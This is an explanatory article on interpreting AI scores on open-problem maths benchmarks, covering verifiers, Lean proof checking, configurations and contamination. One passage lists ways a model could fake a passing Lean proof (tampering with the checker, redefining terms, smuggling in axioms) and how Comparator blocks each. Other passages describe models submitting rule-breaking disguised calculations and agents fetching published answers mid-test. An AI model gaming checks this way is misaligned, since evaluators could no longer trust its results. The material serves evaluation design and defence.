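# Reading AI Benchmark Scores on Unsolved Research Problems: Capability, Contamination, Elicitation and Reasoning Budgets

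## What a score on unsolved problems measures

An open problem is a research question with no known complete solution as of a stated date. An open-problem benchmark is a fixed list of such questions with a rule for deciding whether a submitted solution counts, and a model's score is the share of the list it solves. Nearly all of these benchmarks are mathematical, partly because mathematicians have long kept public lists of unsolved questions and partly because a computer can often check a proposed answer. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 records of research problems across ten fields, and 93.4% of them came from mathematics.

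The score depends not only on the model but also on how long the evaluator let it reason, how much it could spend, which tools and instructions it had, how many attempts counted, and whether it had already been exposed to a solution. Two evaluators can therefore run the same model on the same problems and honestly report scores that differ by a factor of two.

### Why evaluators turned to open problems

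*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of school competition problems, as saturated, meaning the best models score so close to full marks that the tests no longer separate them. Evaluators responded with research-level questions whose answers only the setters knew. The best known set is FrontierMath, 338 original problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Scores on FrontierMath soon rose too. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier early in 2026, and by the middle of the year the company's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5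 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such tests, which is that if every answer is already known, a model can at most match human knowledge, and it produces nothing new by doing so.

An unsolved problem also has no known solution for a model to memorise. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a solution to a problem it is later tested on, and it can affect any published test with an answer key. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) treats protection from leaks as a secondary advantage of open problems, and finding out whether AI can advance a research field as the main reason to use them. That order seems right, because the protection is temporary. Once someone publishes a solution, the protection covers only models with an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date after which material is absent from a model's training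 data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 problems that were all open in August 2026, and 17 of them had been solved by 29 October.

### Judging an answer that nobody has

Grading is simple when the answer is known. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a correct answer earns one point. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) distinguishes open problems from even the hardest tests of this kind, whose expected results already exist when the tasks are created. An open problem instead needs a verifier, meaning a program, proof checker or panel of referees that accepts or rejects a submitted solution.

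Checking answers with a program suits problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one when the problem joined the list in February 2026, but an ordinary computer can check a candidate in moments. Most open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski points out, and no finite object settles them. An answer can also pass a program's check without solving the problem. In qtBench, a list of problems in algebraic combinatorics, a contrived rule can reproduce all the data without explaining any of it. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, therefore send whatever passes their program to an AI judge and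 then to a mathematician.

Benchmarks can include general statements by using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) accepts a Lean proof of a conjecture or of its negation, so even a false conjecture is a fair task. The drawback is that a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument relies on.

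First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, had thirty expert reviewers grade solutions written in ordinary prose for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Its problems are new to the public, but the contributors had already solved them, in at most 12 pages, and had kept the solutions offline. Every First Proof problem therefore has a solution that a person can find, which is not guaranteed for truly open problems. According to Adamczewski, Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the entries in FrontierMath: Open Problems cannot be solved in the form required, so nobody knows the highest attainable score on that list.

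The main benchmarks are these. Epoch AI has put the name FrontierMath on three of them, which are easy to confuse.

| Benchmark | Source | Problems | What accepts a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | Wang and colleagues | 113, mostly unsolved, asking for a formula, a better bound or a new object | A program |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI | About 50, contributed by working mathematicians | A program written for each problem |
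| qtBench | Cainelli and colleagues | 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics | A program, an AI judge, then an expert |
| OEIS Open | Adamczewski | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | A Lean checker |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős | A Lean checker |
| OpenFrontiers | Yao and colleagues | 110 problems solved in 2026 and 90 still open | Two Lean checkers |
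| First Proof | First Proof | Ten per batch, solved privately beforehand | Expert referees |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Epoch AI | 338 with known answers | Comparison with the known answer |

### One run, from statement to verdict

FrontierMath Erdős includes a conjecture by Erdős and Ernst Straus that, for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Adamczewski and Bloom's protocol turns the conjecture into a test as follows.

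Someone first has to write the conjecture in Lean. If the Lean statement differs from what the mathematicians meant, a valid proof of it settles a different question. The evaluator then picks a model and, where the vendor offers the setting, a reasoning effort such as low, high or max, which influences how long the model reasons before it answers. Cainelli and colleagues, for instance, identify the system in their baseline run as GPT-6 Astra (High), an OpenAI model at its high setting.

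The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and determines when a run ends. First Proof and many others call this a harness. Adamczewski and Bloom's scaffold supplies a command line, a text editor, persistent memory, a to-do list and the option to delegate parts of the job to subagents. The tools include Lean, its mathematical library Mathlib, and software for algebra and numerical work. The machine has no network connection, which blocks retrieval, meaning finding a published solution during the test, for example by web search. Instead, the model gets an offline store of 476,000 mathematics papers, none dated after 2022.

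The budget is the total tokens, money or time allowed for one attempt at one problem, here $300 and 72 hours. Tokens are the word pieces in which models read and write text. Some runs also have an output token limit, which caps how much text a model may produce in one response or one run. FrontierMath's older scaffold for questions with known answers counts input and output tokens together. Once the total reaches 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit whatever answer it has, and at a million it stops the conversation.

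Adamczewski and Bloom allow one attempt per conjecture. Other evaluators allow several and count a problem as solved if any of them works. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

The attempt ends when the model submits a proof that passes or when the budget runs out. Only the Lean source leaves the model's machine. A checker called Comparator compiles it on a separate machine, confirms that it proves the exact statement given using only permitted axioms, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. A pass adds one to the score and any other result adds nothing, so the score does not distinguish a model that made no progress from one that was one lemma short.

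The evaluator made a choice at nearly every stage. The effort, limits, scaffold, tools, prompt and number of attempts make up the configuration, and changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Three meanings of "capability"

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), Terence Tao (2026) writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can do some tasks with some success rate. The word "capability" is loose enough that people who fill in the blanks differently can argue about it without disagreeing on any fact. Benchmark scores require distinguishing three ways of filling in the blanks.

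"Capability" can mean what a model did in one configuration, which is all we observe in a run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is suitably narrow in saying that the model solved a certain share of the list "in this scaffold, at this budget".

It can also mean the most that the model can do within a stated budget, using whatever prompt, scaffold or settings work best. Finding that out takes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, settings and persistence. A better configuration may always exist, so the best measured score is a lower bound. The gap between a model's score under a fixed protocol and its best measured score can be wide. Adamczewski and Bloom's best model solved 2 of the 68 conjectures under the fixed protocol, and 5 when all their further attempts, with larger budgets and other set-ups, are counted.

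A score can also be read as an estimate of how the model would do on new problems of the same kind. The list is then a sample, and the quality of the estimate depends on how the problems were chosen. Adamczewski drew 100 conjectures at random from the 492 in OEIS Open, so a score on the 100 is a fair estimate of the score on all 492. The 492 are not a random sample of mathematics, though. They come from a selection in which a Gemini model was told to leave out famous problems, and Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom chose problems he judged interesting and difficult enough, and seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different).

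An invented case shows the three meanings coming apart. Take one model and a list of 100 supposedly open problems:

- Four have a proof online that the evaluator missed. It predates the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model reproduces it every time.
- Twenty are within reach. One attempt at medium effort, costing $20, succeeds with a chance of 0.3; one at high effort, costing $100, succeeds with a chance of 0.6.
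- Fifteen are harder. Medium effort never solves them, and high effort does so with a chance of 0.2.
- The remaining 61 are beyond the model.

| Run | Leaked | Within reach | Harder | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, medium effort, $20 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10% |
| One attempt, high effort, $100 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 19% |
| Five attempts, medium effort, $100 in all | 4 | 16.6 | 0 | 21% |
| The same five attempts on 100 new problems | 0 | 16.6 | 0 | 17% |

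The 16.6 comes from pass@5. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which leaves a 0.83 chance of solving each of the twenty problems. The last row assumes the same mix of difficulty, but replaces the four leaked problems with four that the model has no chance of solving.

The model scores 10% in one configuration, 21% with the best use of $100 that anyone has tried, and 17% on fresh problems. All three figures are correct. A laboratory that wants to know before release what a determined user could get out of the model needs something like the 21%, while the 17% is more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to try it on next year's questions. Someone comparing two models could reasonably use the 10%, provided both are run in the same configuration. Even the 10% is an average, because twenty of the problems each have a 0.3 chance of being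 solved, and repeating the same run could easily give 8% or 12%.

### Announced results and controlled tests

Much of the public evidence about AI and open problems comes from announcements of particular solutions. Tao objects that most of this evidence was not gathered under controlled scientific conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his objections into four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed cost, human guidance and contamination. They add another, the lack of any comparison across models.

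Reporting bias is the plainest problem. "Successes are announced and failures are not," Tao writes, and a count of solved problems means little without the number tried. Laboratories have begun to report that number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's release of October 2026 covered 372 of about 4,000 problems posed to its model, or about 9%. The model fully solved about 63% of the 372, some 234 problems, so the rate of full solutions was about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

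Cost includes both the computing used and the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to $100–$1,000. But one of the largest results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from outside the standard procedure, so the average is a poor guide to its cost.

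How much people steered the work is even harder to establish. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs. Even full disclosure may not settle the question. When a team of people working with AI solved a well-known problem about the Mathieu group M23, one of them said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Epoch AI at first credited that solution to humans, and a month later created a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

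Tao uses "contamination" to mean the extent to which an announced solution was already in the literature. Announcements usually report one system's results on problems that no other system attempted under the same conditions, so readers cannot tell whether a rival system or last year's model would have done as well.

A controlled benchmark can remove four of these five weaknesses if the evaluator follows the protocol. The list of problems is fixed in advance and the evaluator reports every result, which prevents reporting bias. The evaluator also discloses the cost by stating a budget. The model works alone in a published scaffold, without human guidance, and every model faces the same problems on the same terms. An evaluator who runs a model five times and publishes only the best run reintroduces reporting bias, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom list their extra attempts separately and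 do not call them a score.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats announcements of AI results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. It presents the benchmark as a "denominator" for judging how common such results are.

No protocol removes contamination, and choosing unsolved problems only partly reduces it. The literature contains no complete solution to an open problem for a model to copy, but it may contain most of the pieces. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research, and they concede that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. They also note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

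## Checking that counted solutions are valid

A benchmark score, the fraction of listed problems with accepted solutions, can be wrong because the verifier accepts an answer that doesn't solve the problem, because it rejects a correct one, or because the list includes problems that no submission could solve. Evaluators without an answer key rely on three automatic checks: they compare a number with a reference value, test an object the model constructed, or run a Lean proof through a proof checker. These checks make different kinds of errors and exclude different parts of mathematics.

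### Matching a number to many digits

Some problems ask for an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only compute approximately. HorizonMath has many of these. One of them concerns a constant that a paper on spinors defines by an integral. The constant is about 1.77425, and the paper gives no formula for it. GPT-5.4 Pro submitted

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. Wang and colleagues wrote a verifier that evaluates such a formula and compares the result with a reference value. The two must agree to 20 digits, or to as many digits of the reference value as the team has verified, if that is fewer. In this case they agreed to 140.

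Agreement does not prove that a formula is exact, and Wang and colleagues call accepted formulas strong conjectures. The more formulas the model could have tried, the weaker the evidence from agreement. A formula with nothing to adjust has about one chance in 10²⁰ of agreeing to 20 digits by accident. A formula with five adjustable whole-number coefficients, each with 10,000 possible values, has 10²⁰ versions, so about one of them should agree to 20 digits by accident. The benchmark shows the model at most five significant figures to discourage this kind of fitting, but a model that can run code can often compute more digits.

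A more common problem is an answer that matches the reference value because it repeats the original calculation in another form. A program that evaluates the integral numerically will match to any number of digits without supplying a formula. HorizonMath therefore forbids numerical integration, numerical root-finding, truncated infinite series and hard-coded constants. A language model, which Wang and colleagues call the compliance checker, reads each submission and rejects those that break the rules. It rejected most of the answers that had passed the numerical check in the three OpenAI runs below (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). The accepted answers include some to the ten HorizonMath problems with known solutions.

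| Run | Accepted | Rejected by the compliance checker | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 | 55% |

Without the compliance checker, the Codex run would have scored 60 out of 113 and GPT-5.6 Sol Max would have scored 29, moving Sol Max from first of the three to last.

The counts were much lower for other companies' models: 13 rejections for Claude Opus 4.6, 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 5 for GLM 5.1 and 4 for Kimi K2.6. Wang and colleagues link the GPT models' high counts to their higher attempt rates. A model that submits an answer even when it has found no formula will sometimes submit a disguised calculation that passes the numerical check, which can't happen if it gives up. Consistent with this, 67% to 81% of the matching answers from the five non-GPT models also broke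 the rules, so the Codex run stands out more for how many answers it submitted than for how often its matching answers were inadmissible.

The compliance checker's mistakes also favour a model that attempts more. If it misses one forbidden answer in twenty, a run with 50 rejections would have gained between two and three false passes on average, and a run with 4 rejections about 0.2. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by having domain experts verify all six accepted answers to unsolved problems.

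The compliance checker can also reject a valid formula because its construction is unusual. Even when the checker works perfectly, the rules exclude results that researchers would want, such as a simplification that makes a physical quantity much easier to compute but does not produce a closed formula. The method also applies only to questions whose answer is a number.

### Checking a constructed object

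When a problem asks for a mathematical object, the answer can be checked exactly. HorizonMath asks for three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10-by-10 grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. When any two of the three squares are overlaid, each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols must appear exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but a short program can test any three that a model submits, and three that pass would prove that they do.

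False acceptances come from bugs in the program, or from problems where the program tests something weaker than the real question. Epoch AI allows problems of the second kind in FrontierMath: Open Problems because including them greatly widens the range of the list. For instance, a program can test whether a submitted method factors certain large integers within a time limit. People believe this is impossible without a general breakthrough, but success on those integers would not prove a general result.

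When a problem asks for a result that beats a record, it also matters whether the record was hard to beat. HorizonMath accepts any strict improvement on the best published figure, even if nobody had tried hard to improve it. Epoch AI tries to include only records that people have put significant effort into breaking, and it retires a problem once its original record is beaten.

False rejections are harder to find because whoever writes the program has to anticipate what a solution will look like before anyone has seen one. Epoch AI tests its programs on variants of the problems with known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. Even so, in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity" (Epoch AI, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom).

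The problems left after excluding questions that require a general proof lean towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially well suited to such problems, so a success rate on constructions may overstate how well AI would do in the rest of mathematics.

### How Comparator blocks a false Lean proof

A Lean proof can establish a general statement, and a pass is a proof rather than evidence for one. The danger is that the model writes the file that the checker has to judge, and Lean is a full programming language. Suppose a model has complete control of its own machine and no real proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture about 4/*n*. Adamczewski and Bloom list the ways in which it could still try to get a pass, and how Comparator stops each one:

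- The model could alter its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the conjecture. This achieves nothing, because Comparator compiles the proof with clean copies.
- Lean can run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, so the submission could contain code that tampers with the verdict. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox with tightly restricted permission to write, and computes the verdict outside.
- The submission could prove an easier theorem, such as the same claim for even *n* only, which takes one line of algebra. Comparator requires the statement to be identical to the evaluator's copy.
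- It could keep the wording of the statement and redefine a term in it so that the claim becomes trivial. Comparator compares every definition on which the statement depends.
- It could assume the result, either by declaring it as an axiom or by using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and "sorry" counts as an extra one.
- It could switch off the kernel's checks during compilation or slip in results that the kernel never saw. Comparator replays the entire proof through the kernel from scratch. A further Lean command settles claims by running compiled code, which a submission can subvert, but that command adds an axiom and so fails the axiom check.

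The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Epoch AI says Lean surely contains bugs but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise.

Two proof checkers can disagree about which solutions are valid. For OEIS Open, the set of conjectures about integer sequences, Adamczewski used SafeVerify, an older checker written by someone else. It also replays proofs through the kernel and compares statements, definitions and axioms. According to SafeVerify, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures. Adamczewski then ran all of the model's submissions through Comparator. Comparator rejected the accepted submissions to five conjectures, whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it hit its resource limits. The count became 147 − 5 + 2 = 144.

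Seven verdicts changed, but the score only moved from 29.9% to 29.3%. That difference hardly matters on a list of 492 problems where the next-best model, GPT-5.5, scored 26%. On FrontierMath Erdős, where the best model solved two problems, one changed verdict would raise or lower the score by half.

### Statements that say the wrong thing

Comparator cannot check whether the Lean statement expresses the conjecture the mathematicians had in mind. A statement that does not is misformalised, but a valid proof of it still adds to the score.

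A small error in formalising a problem can make a counted solution invalid. The Erdős–Straus conjecture applies to *n* above 2. If the person formalising it forgot that condition, the statement would also require three different fractions with numerator 1 to add up to 2 when *n* = 2. This is impossible, because the largest possible total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. A model could disprove the faulty statement in a few lines, and its score would count a famous conjecture as settled.

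Sometimes it is unclear whether a solution counts because the original problem is ambiguously worded. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 Lean statements drawn from Erdős problems. Part of problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved, so one could accurately report either nine successes or four.

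Conjectures about integer sequences carry less of this risk, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Adamczewski still thinks OEIS Open probably has some misformalised entries. He expects these to be easier than the real conjectures, which would raise scores, but sees little reason for them to strongly favour one model over another. If he is right, the ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. A formalisation error can also make a statement harder than intended, and people are unlikely to notice such an error because no model solves the statement.

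The usual precaution is for a person to compare the statement with the original problem, at the latest when a model solves it. Human reviewers checked all 44 OEIS conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues' system resolved and found no misformalisation. For FrontierMath Erdős, AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements and Bloom reviewed each of them. Epoch AI still warns that errors may exist and is seeking further expert review.

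### Why a Lean-only score can be too low

An OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in 2026 with an 18-page proof. A separate effort to write the proof in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI explains that the proof uses a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The paper could cite that result, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

A model that found the same argument during a Lean benchmark would probably have scored zero. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens, 1.2 million lines come to 12 million tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, writing the file once without mistakes would use the entire $300 that FrontierMath Erdős allows for a problem. A zero on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the mathematical idea, especially in fields that Lean's library covers poorly. Epoch AI chose not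 to use Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly because nobody can predict how much work it will take to formalise an unknown solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. To find out by how much, an evaluator could also ask the model for ordinary written proofs and send the promising ones to referees, but this would require the human labour that Lean was supposed to save.

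Lean benchmarks also don't count some good mathematics. Each conjecture must be stated using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them, and only a proof or disproof earns credit. Mathematicians would often treat a conjecture as dealt with if someone showed that it implies a famous unsolved problem such as the Collatz conjecture, but that result earns no credit on OEIS Open or FrontierMath Erdős.

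### Problems that no submission can solve

A program that checks whether an object has the required properties cannot confirm that no such object exists. If none exists, every model must fail the task. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the entries in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable. It combined very rough guesses about each entry to get this range, and it is more confident in the lower figure than in the upper. Some entries may count as unsolvable only because the object is too large for a computer to check.

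On a list of 50, that leaves between 30 and 45 solvable problems. A model that solves six has solved 12% of the list, but between 13% and 20% of the solvable problems. This uncertainty does not affect a comparison between two models on the same list, but it matters to anyone who takes a low score as a sign of how far AI still has to go, or who is waiting for a score of 100%.

Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians broadly agree that no solution exists, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept significant ones where opinion was divided. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, the conjecture that a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly.

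The rules for retiring problems also change the denominator. Epoch AI removes a problem if people solve it or prove that the object it asks for does not exist. If an AI system proves that the object does not exist, Epoch AI marks the problem as solved by AI. Suppose AI solves five of 50 problems and people solve another five. Dividing AI's five by the 45 that remain gives 11%, although AI solved 10% of the original list. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this benchmark, and anyone who calculates one should use the list as it stood when the models ran.

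Lean benchmarks that accept disproofs largely avoid unsolvable problems, except for statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms. FrontierMath Erdős also splits one open question, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, into three conjectures. The problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, though the usual axioms may not settle which, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each value. Proving any one of them disproves the other two, so a single discovery could be worth three of the benchmark's 68 points, more than the best model's total score.

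### The correction of FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

Known answers do not guarantee a sound test either. Experts wrote the answer key for FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, but Epoch AI found in 2026 that a large part of the benchmark was faulty.

The first corrections were small. In January, two problems in the hardest tier turned out to have errors that had affected earlier scores, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other had an error in its statement, so the models had been answering the wrong question and Epoch AI had to run the problem again. It did so only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of a public sample problem, which several models had been answering correctly as worded.

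An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to a notice dated 11 May in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar.

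GPT-5.2's scores give an idea of the size of the effect. The model scored 17% on Tier 4 under version 1, according to an Epoch AI chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% under version 2, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Excluding the two public samples, that is about 8 of 48 problems before the correction and 13 of 41 after it. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would have raised the score only to 8 of 41, or just under 20%. Most of the rise must therefore come from problems that stayed on the list, where a corrected statement or answer allowed the model to earn the point. Some of it could also be due to chance or a difference in settings, since the chart shows GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and the later figure has no stated effort level.

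Scores from the first version are therefore not comparable with scores from the second. Someone who compared GPT-5.2's 17% with a newer model's version 2 score would credit the newer model with about 15 points that came from the correction. The much larger rise on Tier 4, to Claude Fable 5's 88%, is real, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scores only 5% on the corrected problems.

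## Checking whether the answer was already available to the model

A valid solution is poor evidence of a model's ability if someone else had already solved the problem and the model had access to their work. Evaluators choose open problems to rule this out, but the list's maintainers can mistake a solved problem for an open one, or a solution can appear after the list is final. A model with a web browser can then find that solution.

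### From copying to ordinary research

In the simplest case, the model reproduces a full solution from its training data. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs from public code repositories. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The same can happen with an open problem once somebody publishes a solution.

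The solution may also be in a paper that the people running the benchmark have never read. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, did not know about. "Open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Finding overlooked papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different skill from proving the theorems in them.

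Sometimes the overlooked paper contains only part of the solution. Epoch AI examined how GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem on FrontierMath's hardest tier that no model had solved before, and reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The tier then had 48 problems, so without this solution the model would have scored about 35% instead of 38%.

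A model can also come across the solution during the test. Somebody had posted a copy of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-written questions, with the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that models with web search scored significantly better when they retrieved that copy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that agents can also find less than the full answer, such as information about the benchmark or the context of a question. For an open problem, a model might similarly find a preprint, forum thread or Lean file in which someone has just solved it.

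Finally, a model may recombine known techniques. This is ordinary research and no reason to discount a solution, though some results are much more interesting than others. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They exempt several famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which many papers had addressed. A benchmark that included both kinds of problem would give each solution the same one point.

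### Five checks for exposure

An evaluator can look for these problems in the following order.

1. Date the first public solution to each problem. For OpenFrontiers, Yao and colleagues use the earliest date they can find, whether it comes from a preprint, a forum post, a new edition of a problem list or a change to a code repository. Later publication in a journal does not reset the date. The search has to include problems that are supposedly still open. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of their benchmark, they found that four of its 30 open problems had been solved in 2026. They also removed a problem they had counted as newly solved, because the answer was already in the literature.

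2. Compare that date with the model's knowledge cutoff. If the vendor does not publish a cutoff, the release date is a safe substitute, because a model cannot have trained on anything that appeared after its release. The substitute is often too strict, since training data usually ends some time before release.

3. Drop every problem whose first solution appeared on or before the cutoff. Each model needs its own list, and the evaluator should report how many problems remain on it.

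4. Block web access or log it. Disconnecting the model's machine may not be enough, because a vendor's servers can run web searches on the model's behalf. Yao and colleagues send all requests through a gateway that removes those tools. The task files can give answers away too. At least 35 of the files from which they took their Lean statements recorded the answer to a solved problem, and they rewrote comments in 47 of their own files that hinted at one.

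5. Read the transcript of every success. The evaluator can compare the web addresses that the model opened with the addresses of known solutions, and look for borrowed notation or unexplained citations. It also helps to search the literature for the solution's main idea, which may turn up a source that nobody knew about.

Evaluators who need to allow web search can block particular sites. *First Proof* publishes its referees' reports, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems had to find the errors those referees had found. The evaluators allowed web search but blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, and they audited the list of sites the systems visited.

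None of these checks is complete. Comparing web addresses catches only solutions the evaluator already knows about, and a transcript may show no trace of something the model learned in training.

### OpenFrontiers with and without the web

Yao and colleagues measured how much web access matters by giving agents the same 50 problems under three conditions. Forty of the problems had solutions from 2026, and ten were still open. In the closed-book condition, the agents could look nothing up. With frozen retrieval, they could search preprints, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site MathOverflow and a catalogue of published papers, but only for material public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution. In the live-web condition, they could search the current web, and the evaluators logged every address.

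Freezing the web takes care because search engines index the current versions of pages. A Wikipedia article created in 2015 may now mention a proof from last month. Yao and colleagues therefore checked every search result against the old version of the page that the agent would see.

Seven agents had three hours and one attempt for each problem under each condition. When they could stop at any time, they produced accepted Lean proofs for the number of the 40 solved problems shown in the table.

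| Model | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who left web access on and ignored the logs would have reported that GPT-6.1-sol solved 15 of 40 problems (38%), when it could solve only 5% unaided.

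Yao and colleagues also ran every agent a second time, telling it to continue when it stopped early. Over both sets of runs, the agents made 560 attempts at the solved problems in each condition. They succeeded 28 times closed-book, 25 times with frozen retrieval and 181 times with the live web. In 167 (92%) of the live-web successes, the agent had fetched a published solution. The solution often came with a Lean proof that the agent could adapt, since 34 of the 40 problems have a public one.

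Erdős problem 152, about sums of Sidon sets, is an example. An agent from Google DeepMind had solved it, and the Lean proof had been public since April 2026. The seven agents failed in all 28 closed-book and frozen-retrieval attempts. With the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

The figure of 167 somewhat overstates how much the agents depended on retrieval, because an agent may fetch the answer to a problem it could have solved alone. This probably happened, since the agents had 28 successes closed-book but only 14 on the live web without fetching a solution. The difference between the live-web and closed-book totals, 153, is a better estimate of what the current web added.

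Unlike the live web, frozen retrieval added nothing overall. If the agents could have found the answers in overlooked older papers, the result with frozen retrieval (25) should have been well above the result without retrieval (28). The live web's advantage therefore came almost entirely from material published in 2026.

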